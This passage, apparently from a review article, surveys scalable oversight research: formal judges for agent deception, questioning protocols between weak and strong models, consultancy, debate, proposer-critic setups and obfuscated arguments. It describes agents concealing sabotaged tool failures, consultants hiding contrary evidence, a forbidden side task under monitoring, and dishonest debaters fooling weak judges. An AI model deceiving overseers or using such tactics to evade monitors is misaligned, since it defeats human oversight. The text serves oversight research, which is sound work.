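The correct labels followed almost the same definition, since the researchers counted a run with sabotaged tools as deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. FormalJudge therefore had something close to the marking scheme, while the plain judges were told only to decide between "honest" and "deceptive". One comparison suggests that this advantage doesn't fully explain FormalJudge's higher scores. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the researchers also tried a version in which the judge wrote its own Python script to check whether tools had failed and whether the agent had disclosed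 it. That version scored 70% to 80%, while FormalJudge scored 90% to 97%. But FormalJudge used formulas that people had prepared, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a formal solver from that of a good fixed checklist. For a formula as simple as the one above, an ordinary program would do as well as Z3.

FormalJudge did less well on two broader benchmarks of agents' safety and obedience to users' constraints. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, its accuracy was between 64% and 84%, depending on the agent and the benchmark, but it still beat the other methods in every case. Three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, set the correct labels by majority vote, so accuracy here means agreement with that majority.

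Zhou, Sheng and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model's two jobs, turning the request into facts and formulas and extracting the facts from the record. Extraction can fail in the same way as the digest in Im's study. In the deception test, the model saw at most 1,500 characters of a file, so it could wrongly conclude that a longer file lacked the requested information. The solver is immune to persuasion because it ignores the agent's explanations. The researchers describe the whole system as immune too, but the language model still reads the agent's final answer to decide whether the agent disclosed a problem, and a vague partial admission could mislead it.

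They also showed agents which formulas they had violated and let them revise their work. On the safety benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds, and Qwen2.5-7B from 30.8% to 49.4%. This feedback is useful if the formulas are right, but an agent revising its booking to satisfy the Paris formula could stop as soon as the hotel stay began on any day after the flight landed.

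## What the overseer gains by asking questions

An overseer can ask about what the generator left out, which checking the answer against a source doesn't show. Suppose a user asks the generator to recommend a laptop. The overseer may have to ask the user what the laptop is for before it can judge the recommendation. It may also ask for a fact it lacks, such as the laptop's weight. If it doubts one of the generator's claims, such as the battery life, it may ask where the figure came from.

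Users usually have no reason to hide what they want, so the overseer mainly has to realise that it should ask. To get a missing fact, the overseer also needs someone who knows it and will share it. Probing a weak point is harder, because the overseer has to suspect the right point and then judge a reply from a generator that may be defending a mistake.

### Why questions could help a limited verifier

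Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a reason to hope that asking questions helps a weaker overseer. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power and may be lying. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) cites the central result. A verifier who only reads a single message can check the problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof, while one who can ask questions can check every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP. PSPACE includes deciding who wins certain board games with perfect play, where a written proof might have to cover a reply to every possible move.

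A small example shows how the questions help. A prover claims to know the sum of f(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The true sum is 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y as a formula in x. An honest prover replies 5x + 3. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
2. A prover who had claimed a sum of 12 would need a different line, such as 5x + 3.5. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 37, and asks the prover to justify the line's value there. Two different lines share at most one point, so the false line almost certainly has a false value at 37, and the prover now has to defend that.
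3. The verifier repeats the procedure for y and finally calculates one value of f without the prover's help. A lie that has survived this far almost certainly fails here.

With two variables, the verifier could just add up the four values. There are about a trillion values with 40 variables, but the verifier needs only 40 rounds.

This result doesn't carry over directly to language models. The verifier's questions have to be unpredictable, because a prover who could predict them could prepare consistent false answers, and the exchange would prove no more than a single written message. A language model's questions are much easier to predict. Rinberg and colleagues rely on this in their protocol, where the stronger model can predict the weaker model's questions by running a copy of it.

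The method also depends on the algebra, which forces a lying prover into further lies that a random test almost always exposes. A false claim about a medical study has no such structure, and a generator can often give a plausible answer to an awkward question. The verifier in the theorem also never miscalculates, but a weak model can ask a good question and then accept a bad answer.

### Asking what the user wanted, and for missing facts

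*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied requests that leave out information a judge needs to evaluate the answers. A good reply to "What book should I read next?" depends on the reader's tastes, and a good explanation of how antibiotics work depends on how much biology the reader knows. The researchers wrote follow-up questions with plausible answers and gave them to the judges. The added context changed the verdicts, sometimes enough to reverse which of two models ranked higher, and the judges relied less on style. Because the researchers supplied the questions and answers, the experiment shows that clarification helps a judge but doesn't test whether a judge would think to ask for it.

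Small models have been poor at asking for missing facts. *Pragmatic Evaluation of Clarifying Questions with Fact-Level Masking* (Toles, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced HotpotQA-FLM, a test built from questions that require several facts. The test removes one necessary fact, lets a model ask a question, and measures how much the reply helps in answering the original question. For example, if the task is to say which of two directors is older and one birth date is missing, the model should ask for that date. Small open models' questions reached only 14% of human performance. Newer small models are probably better at this, but any overseer that asks questions needs the skill this test isolates, which is noticing what it doesn't know.

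### Ten yes/no questions

Rinberg and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a weak model gains by questioning a strong one. Their subject was data compression. If a small model can reach a large model's answer with the help of ten yes/no replies, the large model only has to send ten bits instead of a full response. The small model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the large one Claude Opus 4.5, both from Anthropic. The protocol has four steps:

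1. Haiku solves a problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution, such as whether a particular step is correct.
3. Opus answers each question with "yes" or "no".
4. Haiku reads the answers and revises its solution.

The researchers measured how much of the capability gap the questions closed. They took the problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not, and calculated the share that Haiku got right after revising.

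The procedure also makes Haiku think about the problem for longer, which might help even if Opus's answers were useless. Haiku therefore answered its own questions in a control condition. In another version, Opus both wrote and answered the questions, and Haiku only revised.

| | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers Haiku's questions | Opus writes and answers the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
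| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
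| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

In the paper's main result, ten answers closed 23% to 72% of the gap on the first five sets, which it classes as easier, and 7% to 38% on the other three. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. More importantly, the control did nearly as well on several sets and better on algebra and AIME, though the difference on AIME was little more than one problem.

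Across all 557 problems, Haiku fixed about 107 by answering its own questions, about 118 when Opus answered them, and about 141 when Opus also wrote the questions. Most of the improvement therefore came without any help from Opus, and Haiku fixed only about 11 more problems when Opus answered its questions.

Some of the improvement in the control may not come from the questions either, because Haiku also got a second attempt and its results vary between attempts. When Haiku simply retried the AIME problems that all the models had solved, it got 59% wrong. By questioning itself, Haiku fixed about 43% of the algebra problems that even Opus had failed, compared with 29% of those that Opus had solved. Evidently, many of the original failures did not happen because Haiku lacked knowledge that only a stronger model could supply.

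In the transcripts of 31% of the successful revisions, Opus had answered "yes" to every question, so it had corrected nothing. In another 37%, Opus mostly answered "yes", but one or two answers exposed a misunderstanding. For example, Haiku asked whether "10 times more than the fourth friend" meant adding ten times that friend's number, and Opus's "no" identified the mistake.

Even a "no" before a successful revision isn't always informative. In one published transcript, Haiku has to work out a shopping bill with a 10% tax on nonfood items. It asks whether $16 is the correct total for $5 of food and $11 of other goods including tax. Opus answers "no", which the researchers describe as revealing an arithmetic error. But $16 is correct and matches the benchmark's answer. Haiku reaches the right answer despite Opus's wrong reply.

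### Why better questions mattered more than better answers

When the exchange failed, Haiku had often asked about the wrong things. On one algebra problem, it checked each step of its factorisation and Opus confirmed them all, but the solution had started from a wrong set-up, which Haiku never asked about. On programming tasks, Haiku asked whether a function should reject a negative radius or whether type hints would be useful, but the bug was elsewhere. An overseer that doesn't know where an error is likely to be can miss it even when every answer it gets is true.

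Haiku could have asked much better questions on AIME. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten yes/no replies can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Haiku could have asked Opus whether each of the ten binary digits of its answer was a 1, and so recovered every answer that Opus knew and could convert correctly. The questions it actually asked recovered 6.9%. Haiku was instructed to ask about its own solution, so it would not naturally have asked for the digits. An overseer that did so would also learn only what the generator's answer was, not whether it was right.

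Letting Opus write the questions helped most on the programming tasks, where success rose from 37.9% to 51.5%, and on Humanity's Last Exam, where it rose from 7.9% to 13.1%. The results were partly similar when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B replaced Haiku. Opus's answers alone raised success by at most about two percentage points over self-questioning. When Opus also wrote the questions, success rose from 6.8% to 13.7% on AIME but hardly changed in algebra or programming.

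Rinberg and colleagues conclude that question quality is a bottleneck. Their results support this for the harder tasks, but the comparison overstates the effect because a question from Opus can itself be a hint. Haiku can learn where to look from the question "Did you handle an empty list?" before anyone answers it. Haiku could not have written these questions, so it received more than ten bits of help.

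Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent gains, which didn't make up for the questions being poor. Haiku also asked the ten questions in one batch, so unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, it couldn't use one answer to choose the next question.

The researchers also tried two rounds of five questions, with a judge that could end the exchange early. In this version, Opus no longer had the correct answers, which it had consulted in the comparison runs. Over all the problems in this test, including those that Opus had failed, the average success rate with Opus answering fell from 26.6% to 22.0%, and its lead over self-questioning fell from 2.7 percentage points to 0.1. Rinberg and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the loss of the correct answers. If so, Opus's replies helped little more than self-questioning when it had to rely on its own solution, as it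 would in practice. The paper is inconsistent about whether Opus also had the correct answers for the results in the table above.

The experiment also differs from oversight because Opus was trying to help, and the questions were about Haiku's solution rather than Opus's. An overseer has to question a generator about the generator's own answer, and a mistaken or deceptive generator may not give helpful replies.

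### Questioning a model that wants to win

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested questioning under those less friendly conditions. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't read. In consultancy, one strong model that had read the story argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two such models each argued for one of the two answers. The models could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were real. The prompt for models facing questions told them to heed the judge but remember that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

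In interactive debate, people who could question the debaters between rounds judged no more accurately than people who only read a finished debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let judges steer the debate toward whatever they were unsure about.

Questions are essential in consultancy because no opponent is there to raise objections. Khan and colleagues compared two versions. In one, a person questioned the consultant and then gave the verdict. In the other, GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, asked the questions, and a person read the exchange and gave the verdict. The study found no significant difference between the two, so people gained no clear advantage from asking the questions themselves.

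When people judged an answer by questioning a single consultant, they gave the wrong verdict 22% of the time. In 74% of those errors, they failed to get crucial evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support that answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. The judges often asked for contrary evidence but didn't get it, so they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding something or there was nothing to find.

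A pointed question is not enough if the person asking it can't check the reply. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' early oversight experiment were better placed to cross-examine the assistant, because they could check its replies and it wasn't trying to win an argument.

The evidence on models' questions is worse. In a test on 400 questions, every model judge became less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters. The researchers don't explain the drop. Each debater had at most 150 words per round, so answering the questions may have left less room for evidence. If so, a weak question would be worse than none. GPT-4-Turbo had clear instructions to ask about suspicious claims, flawed reasoning and unverified quotations, so a lack of guidance did not cause the drop.

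People's questions may have been more useful to a model that read them. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence as a judge matched its accuracy better in debates where people had asked the questions than in the other set-ups. Khan and colleagues think this is because it could read the human judge's comments, which may have revealed what the person doubted. They didn't compare the questions themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people asked more pointed ones.

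In consultancy, model judges became more accurate with more rounds of questions, but consultants became less persuasive whether they argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant said. If so, part of the benefit came from greater scepticism rather than from anything the judge learned. Simply telling the judge to be sceptical might achieve some of the same effect, though it could also lead the judge to reject more correct answers.

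*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports another null result, in a different setting where the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In a pilot with the open model Qwen3.5-122B, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy, and the researchers dropped the feature. They report no figures, and a small pilot could easily miss a modest benefit. Still, questions may plausibly add little in debates, because each debater already has an incentive to point out weaknesses in the other's case and is usually better placed than the judge to find them.

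Questions seem to have helped more in *Interactive Monitoring*, where a monitor's questions made an AI agent less likely to complete a forbidden side task. This benefit came from a change in the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on the monitor's verdicts becoming more accurate.

### Testing the product instead of questioning its maker

If the generator has built something that runs on a computer, an overseer can use it instead of asking about it, which avoids the problem of unhelpful replies. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had models judge websites and games this way in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. A game's code can look fine even though the player's character falls through the floor, which someone playing the game would notice at once. An agent looks at the screen, chooses an action such as a click or a key press, and sees what happens, usually for up to 30 actions. Each action can depend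 on the result of the last, unlike the ten questions that Haiku sent to Opus in one batch. A judge then reads the record of the session along with the code.

One test used 412 requirements for games, such as that the player must be able to stand on platforms. These came from the complaints of people who had asked AI agents to build the games, and human reviewers confirmed whether each requirement was met. The judge had to say which requirements were met.

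| | Reading the code only | Also using the game |
|---|---|---|
| Broken requirements identified | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Working requirements identified | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | 77.0% | 81.6% |

Playing the game mainly helped the judge find real faults, and it didn't make the judge more likely to report false ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models tested, identified 71.1% of the broken requirements by playing, so even the best judge missed nearly three in ten. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, identified 65.2% by playing, slightly more than the 63.0% for reading the code alone. Access to the product may therefore make up for some lack of ability, although a two-point difference is small for a test of this size.

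Chi and colleagues also asked judges to predict which of two websites a person had preferred, using 6,858 pairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time from the code, 67.6% with a screenshot, and 69.1% when it also had the record of an agent using the site. The screenshot accounted for more than half of the total gain. GPT-5.6 Luna gained nothing from either addition, and the researchers suspect it is good at reading code but poor at using visual information.

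As with questions, how well the agent chose what to try mattered. An agent that reacted to each result produced more useful records than one that planned all its actions in advance. Random clicking still helped somewhat, which suggests that anyone who opens the product can easily find some faults. Random clicking is less promising for games, where few random actions do anything meaningful.

The method also helped with repairing faults. GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fix the broken games and checked its own work after each attempt. Within five attempts, it repaired 75.5% of the broken requirements when it could play the games, and 55.4% when it could only read the code. GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether each repair had worked. Sol also played the games, so it could have favoured repairs that Luna had checked by playing. But Luna still did better with play when Sol judged only from the code.

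An overseer that tests a product doesn't have to judge the generator's arguments, which is where the human judges in consultancy failed. A deceptive generator could still write software that behaves well under the tests the generator expects, so it matters that the tests are unpredictable, like the questions in an interactive proof. And many outputs, such as a legal opinion or a plan for a clinical trial, aren't things an overseer can simply run.

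The overseer also has to know what to test. In the results above, the judge had a list of requirements to check. When Chi and colleagues gave judges the games without a list and asked them to find what was broken, the task remained difficult whether or not the judges could play the games.

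## What a critic or an opposing model adds

An overseer that can't choose useful questions or tests can leave that choice to a second strong model, which understands the answer about as well as the generator does. If the second model has an incentive to find fault, it can point the overseer to the step, quotation or input where the answer fails. The overseer then has to check only that objection instead of the whole answer.

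### Consultancy, debate and critics

Researchers have tried several versions of this, which differ in who speaks and who chooses the positions.

| Set-up | Who argues | How they get their positions |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One strong model | The experimenter assigns an answer, which is wrong half the time |
| Open consultancy | One strong model | It argues for the answer it believes |
| Debate | Two strong models | The experimenter assigns them opposite answers |
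| Open debate | Two strong models | One argues for the answer it believes, and the other must oppose it |
| Proposer-critic debate | A proposer and a critic | The proposer defends its own answer, and the critic agrees or disagrees |

The speakers usually have a fixed number of rounds. They can reason in private, but the judge sees only their arguments. At the end, the judge picks one of two answers or, in proposer-critic debate, decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

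A judge that always believes the consultant scores 50% in ordinary consultancy, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80% but still catches no errors. Ordinary consultancy is therefore an easy baseline for debate to beat. A harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than alone.

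### Why a false answer should be harder to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Their central claim was that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In the example of the drug that worked in only one of five studies, a consultant can cite that study and stop there. An opponent only has to name the other four, which the judge can look up. The defender must then explain away four results, and each explanation gives the opponent something new to attack. An opponent can also attack a true answer, but its defender has a true reply each time.

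The proposal has a mathematical version, close to the interactive proofs in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a board game. One debater plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to recognise who has won at the end. If White can force a win, the debater playing White has a good answer to every move, so a single game settles the question. The judge doesn't need to ask unpredictable questions, because the opponent chooses the moves that test White's claim. With perfect debaters, such a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the same large class that a verifier can decide by questioning a prover.

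The result depends on perfect play and on a judge that never misreads the final position. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope for debate as a game in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium, a state in which neither could do better by changing strategy. Debaters would have to reach such an equilibrium through training, but the experiments below use existing models that were only prompted to argue.

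Prompted models seem to argue more persuasively for the truth. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models, and found that debaters persuaded the judge more often when they were arguing for the correct answer. The advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Kenton and colleagues also found that all five of their debaters did better on the correct side, but the advantage did not clearly grow with persuasiveness when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Developers train chat models to be honest, so some of the advantage may come from models tending to avoid lying or having had little practice at it.

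### Early results depended on what the judge could see

In the first tests, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write one or two turns of argument about questions on a long story, and the arguments didn't significantly help human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) held longer debates in which people who had read the story argued before judges who hadn't. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped.

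A year later, Khan and colleagues got debate to work with models in the experiment where the judge chose between two answers about a story that only the debaters could read. GPT-4-Turbo generated 16 candidates for each speech, and the system used the one that looked most persuasive.

| Share of questions answered correctly | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
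| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate raised the model judge's accuracy from chance to three in four. A judge that could read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by not seeing the text.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the strong models were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is probably the best evidence for debate in the early work. Developers can expect models to become more persuasive whether or not anyone wants them to, so an oversight method is much more useful if it improves as this happens instead of getting worse.

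But the judge in this experiment was often as capable as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story. When both sides quote the text, the debate is partly a way of getting the text to the judge, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a judge could follow an argument that is too hard for it.

Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about 5 million model calls. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so their only advantage was ability. The ninth task used questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and four models served as judges. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task, but its advantage over the judge answering alone depended on the task.

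| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same as the debaters | Better | Worse |

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative for oversight, since both models were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. When nothing was hidden from the judge, one gained from debate and the other showed no significant gain. Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the article itself. An overseer should therefore have the source document whenever possible, because a debate about it is a poor substitute.

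Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges here too, but the effect was smaller than in Khan's study and appeared mainly when the article was hidden. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training was part of the problem, because models get a lot of practice answering questions and very little weighing two sides of an argument. They suggest training judges for the task.

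### When the consultant believes its own mistake

Real generators argue for the answer they would choose themselves, which is sometimes wrong, rather than for one assigned at random. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at the consultancies in which the consultant's assigned answer was also the one it would have chosen.

The judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. Their accuracy was therefore high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong, as it would be for a judge that simply agreed. The consultant's speeches barely helped the judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

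Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the first debater had chosen the right answer, because the opponent persuaded them to reject some correct answers, but much more accurate when the first debater was wrong. Overall accuracy was about equal when nothing was hidden, and higher in open consultancy when the article was hidden. A developer comparing only overall accuracy would have seen no reason to add an opponent, even though the opponent helped judges reject wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

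In both kinds of debate, though, the experimenter makes one debater argue against the truth. If the first debater is right, its opponent has to invent objections, and a weak judge may believe them. A critic that is free to agree avoids this problem.

### Proposer-critic debate with newer models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, tested such a critic in May 2026. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and producing a new grid exactly. Tests or stored solutions showed whether each answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

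One strong model, the proposer, wrote the answer, and a second copy of it acted as critic. The table shows how the judge's macro-F1 changed relative to open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer and nobody replied. Macro-F1 is low for a judge that always agrees.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Share of problems each solves | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
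| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points, not significant |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell from 14 points to 7.3. The researchers had originally urged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct answers in consultancy, so part of the 14-point gain came from a poor baseline. They consider 7.3 the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains could be inflated too.

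Where the critic helped, it did so mostly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected correct answers stayed about the same. A consultant's speech made judges generally more willing to agree, whereas the critic gave them a specific reason to disagree and seldom made up objections to correct answers. Most of the critic's own mistakes were approvals of wrong answers.

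A second consultant working independently of the first used about as much computation as a critic but did not close the gap, so the extra text was not the cause, at least on the programming problems.

### Whether the critic knows more than the judge

The capability gap doesn't explain which pairs benefited. Solve rates differed by about nine points in both the first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, but only the Qwen judge gained from a critic.

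Nor does the fact that checking is easier than solving. In every pair, the strong model was right more often when it checked answers than when it solved the problems, including the two pairs for which the critic was useless. What separated the pairs was how much better the critic was at checking than the judge already was. The researchers measured this as

critic's advantage = critic's macro-F1 − macro-F1 of the judge when it sees only the answer

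The advantage was clearly positive for the three pairs that improved. It was slightly negative for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points for the weaker Qwen pair, so these judges could gain almost nothing from their critics. A judge can be much worse than its critic at solving problems but about as good at checking solutions, which fits the weak relationship between solving and judging in other experiments.

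It is unclear whether critics will keep an advantage as generators improve. In a study of model-written critiques, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

In the pairs that improved, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. A developer could have got nearly the same result by dropping the judge and using the critic's verdict. The reason to keep a weak judge is that its developer trusts it more than the critic, which matters only if the critic might mislead. Nobody in this experiment asked the critics to mislead, so the results show that a weak judge can use an honest critic's knowledge but don't test how well it would resist a dishonest critic.

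### Whether the judge checks the objection

The value of criticism also depends on whether the judge tests the objections or summarises what each side said and picks a side. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had worked something out for itself.

| Judge | Sees only the answer | Also sees one critique | Sees the full debate |
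|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges did less of their own checking once they had a critic, and seem to have relied on the critic instead. Their scores didn't fall, presumably because their critics were about as accurate as they were. With a worse critic, or a dishonest one, the same habit could seriously reduce their accuracy.

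Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's post about the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes a programming problem that asks for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, s. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only if it was less than n, the number of nodes, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples, made a neat table of checks and accepted the program, without trying any input that the proposer hadn't thought of. The critic gave the correct minimum and a failing case, n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge then worked out the minimum again, traced the case through the program and changed its verdict.

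The critic had turned a question about a whole program into a sum the judge could do, without making the judge any better at programming.

In a case the judge got wrong, a program from gpt-oss-120B gave the right result for every n from 1 upward but failed at n = 0, and the critic identified this exact failure. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote another table of checks, in which the row for n = 0 relied on a special case that the code did not contain. The judge dismissed the critic's correct objection with high confidence, although reading a few lines of the program would have confirmed it.

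Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis that fits their experiments. Every pair met both conditions or neither, so the data can't show whether one matters more. In their post, they describe the split more simply, as a minimum level of capability the judge needs. That is also possible, since the three pairs that improved were the most capable. In the paper, they say they can't cleanly separate the critic's advantage from general capability.

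The same post reports a problem with debates outside code and logic. In trial debates about mathematics problems, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, but models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published within the previous few months. A judge that followed a critic's correct objection to a bad step could therefore mark a right answer wrong. Such objections help the judge only when the answer depends on the reasoning being criticized.

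### Rebuttals made no difference

On the tasks in this study, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges that also read the rebuttals, so a single critique could replace the full debate and would take less computation. In the three pairs that improved, the two formats led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

This agrees with Kenton's finding about the number of rounds, but it fits poorly with the theory, because in the board-game argument all the power of debate comes from the exchange of moves. If a single objection settles the matter, then a short refutation existed and the judge could check it, which is the easy case. So these experiments are good evidence for critics but provide very little evidence about the long debates needed for problems no single objection can settle. Rebuttals might also become useful if developers trained models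 to use them, which the study didn't try.

### Judges that cannot handle an argument

An opponent can also make things worse, as it did for some AI judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. People did better on the same science and technology questions. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which is still not far above chance (50%), while a consultancy left it roughly unchanged. The researchers had balanced the participants so that about half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

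Panels also helped human judges, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups cast weighted votes after the debate. No panel format significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with up to seven on a panel. In panels of similar AI judges, minorities that started with the right answer switched more often than minorities that started with the wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive in this setting, which is the opposite of what debate needs. In more diverse panels, the wrong minorities switched more often.

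A very weak judge may do better when the strong models work together instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two consultants work through their disagreement step by step toward a shared answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but was 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger judges. Presumably, a stronger judge can learn from opposing arguments that would confuse a weak one. The result comes from one pair of consultants. Agreement also protects the judge only if the consultants don't make the same mistake, and capable models have many mistakes in common.

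### Arguments too long to refute

The argument for debate assumes that an honest debater who knows a claim is false can also show where it goes wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way this can fail, which they called *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in 1,000 steps, all of which look plausible and one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, perhaps from separate evidence, but can't find the wrong step without an enormous amount of work. If it has to attack one step, it will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. It can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart. Cross-examining the dishonest debater wouldn't necessarily help, because it may not know where the error is either.

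This problem comes from the rules of debate, not from weak judges or badly trained models. Making both debaters smarter doesn't remove it, because the dishonest debater can then build a longer argument.

Irving has worked on the theory since then with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In 2023, they designed debates in which the honest side needs only a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. In 2025, they answered obfuscated arguments with *prover-estimator debate*, which changes what the honest side has to do:

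1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover says where the estimates are too high or too low, and the debate moves to one of the disputed claims.
4. The process repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check.

The estimator can cast doubt on the argument without finding the error. In the example above, it could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is too low to accept the argument. To win, the prover would have to show that some estimate is badly wrong, which it can't do when nearly all the steps are right.

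But a correct proof with 1,000 steps would also get 37% from an estimator that couldn't check it. The guarantee therefore depends on *stability*, which means that small changes in the estimates for the parts don't make a large difference to the conclusion. Under that condition, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence may be stable, but a long chain in which the conclusion depends on every link is not. We don't yet know how many of the questions people would want to put to a very capable AI have stable arguments, and the answer is important for this approach.

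The experiments above were unlikely to run into the problem, because their questions were short enough for one good objection to settle and the researchers didn't train anyone to build arguments with hidden flaws.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Irving

Better results on tasks like these would not persuade some critics of debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, mainly about scalable oversight. *Transcript*, published by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records the exchange. Yudkowsky opened by saying that today's human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superhuman systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

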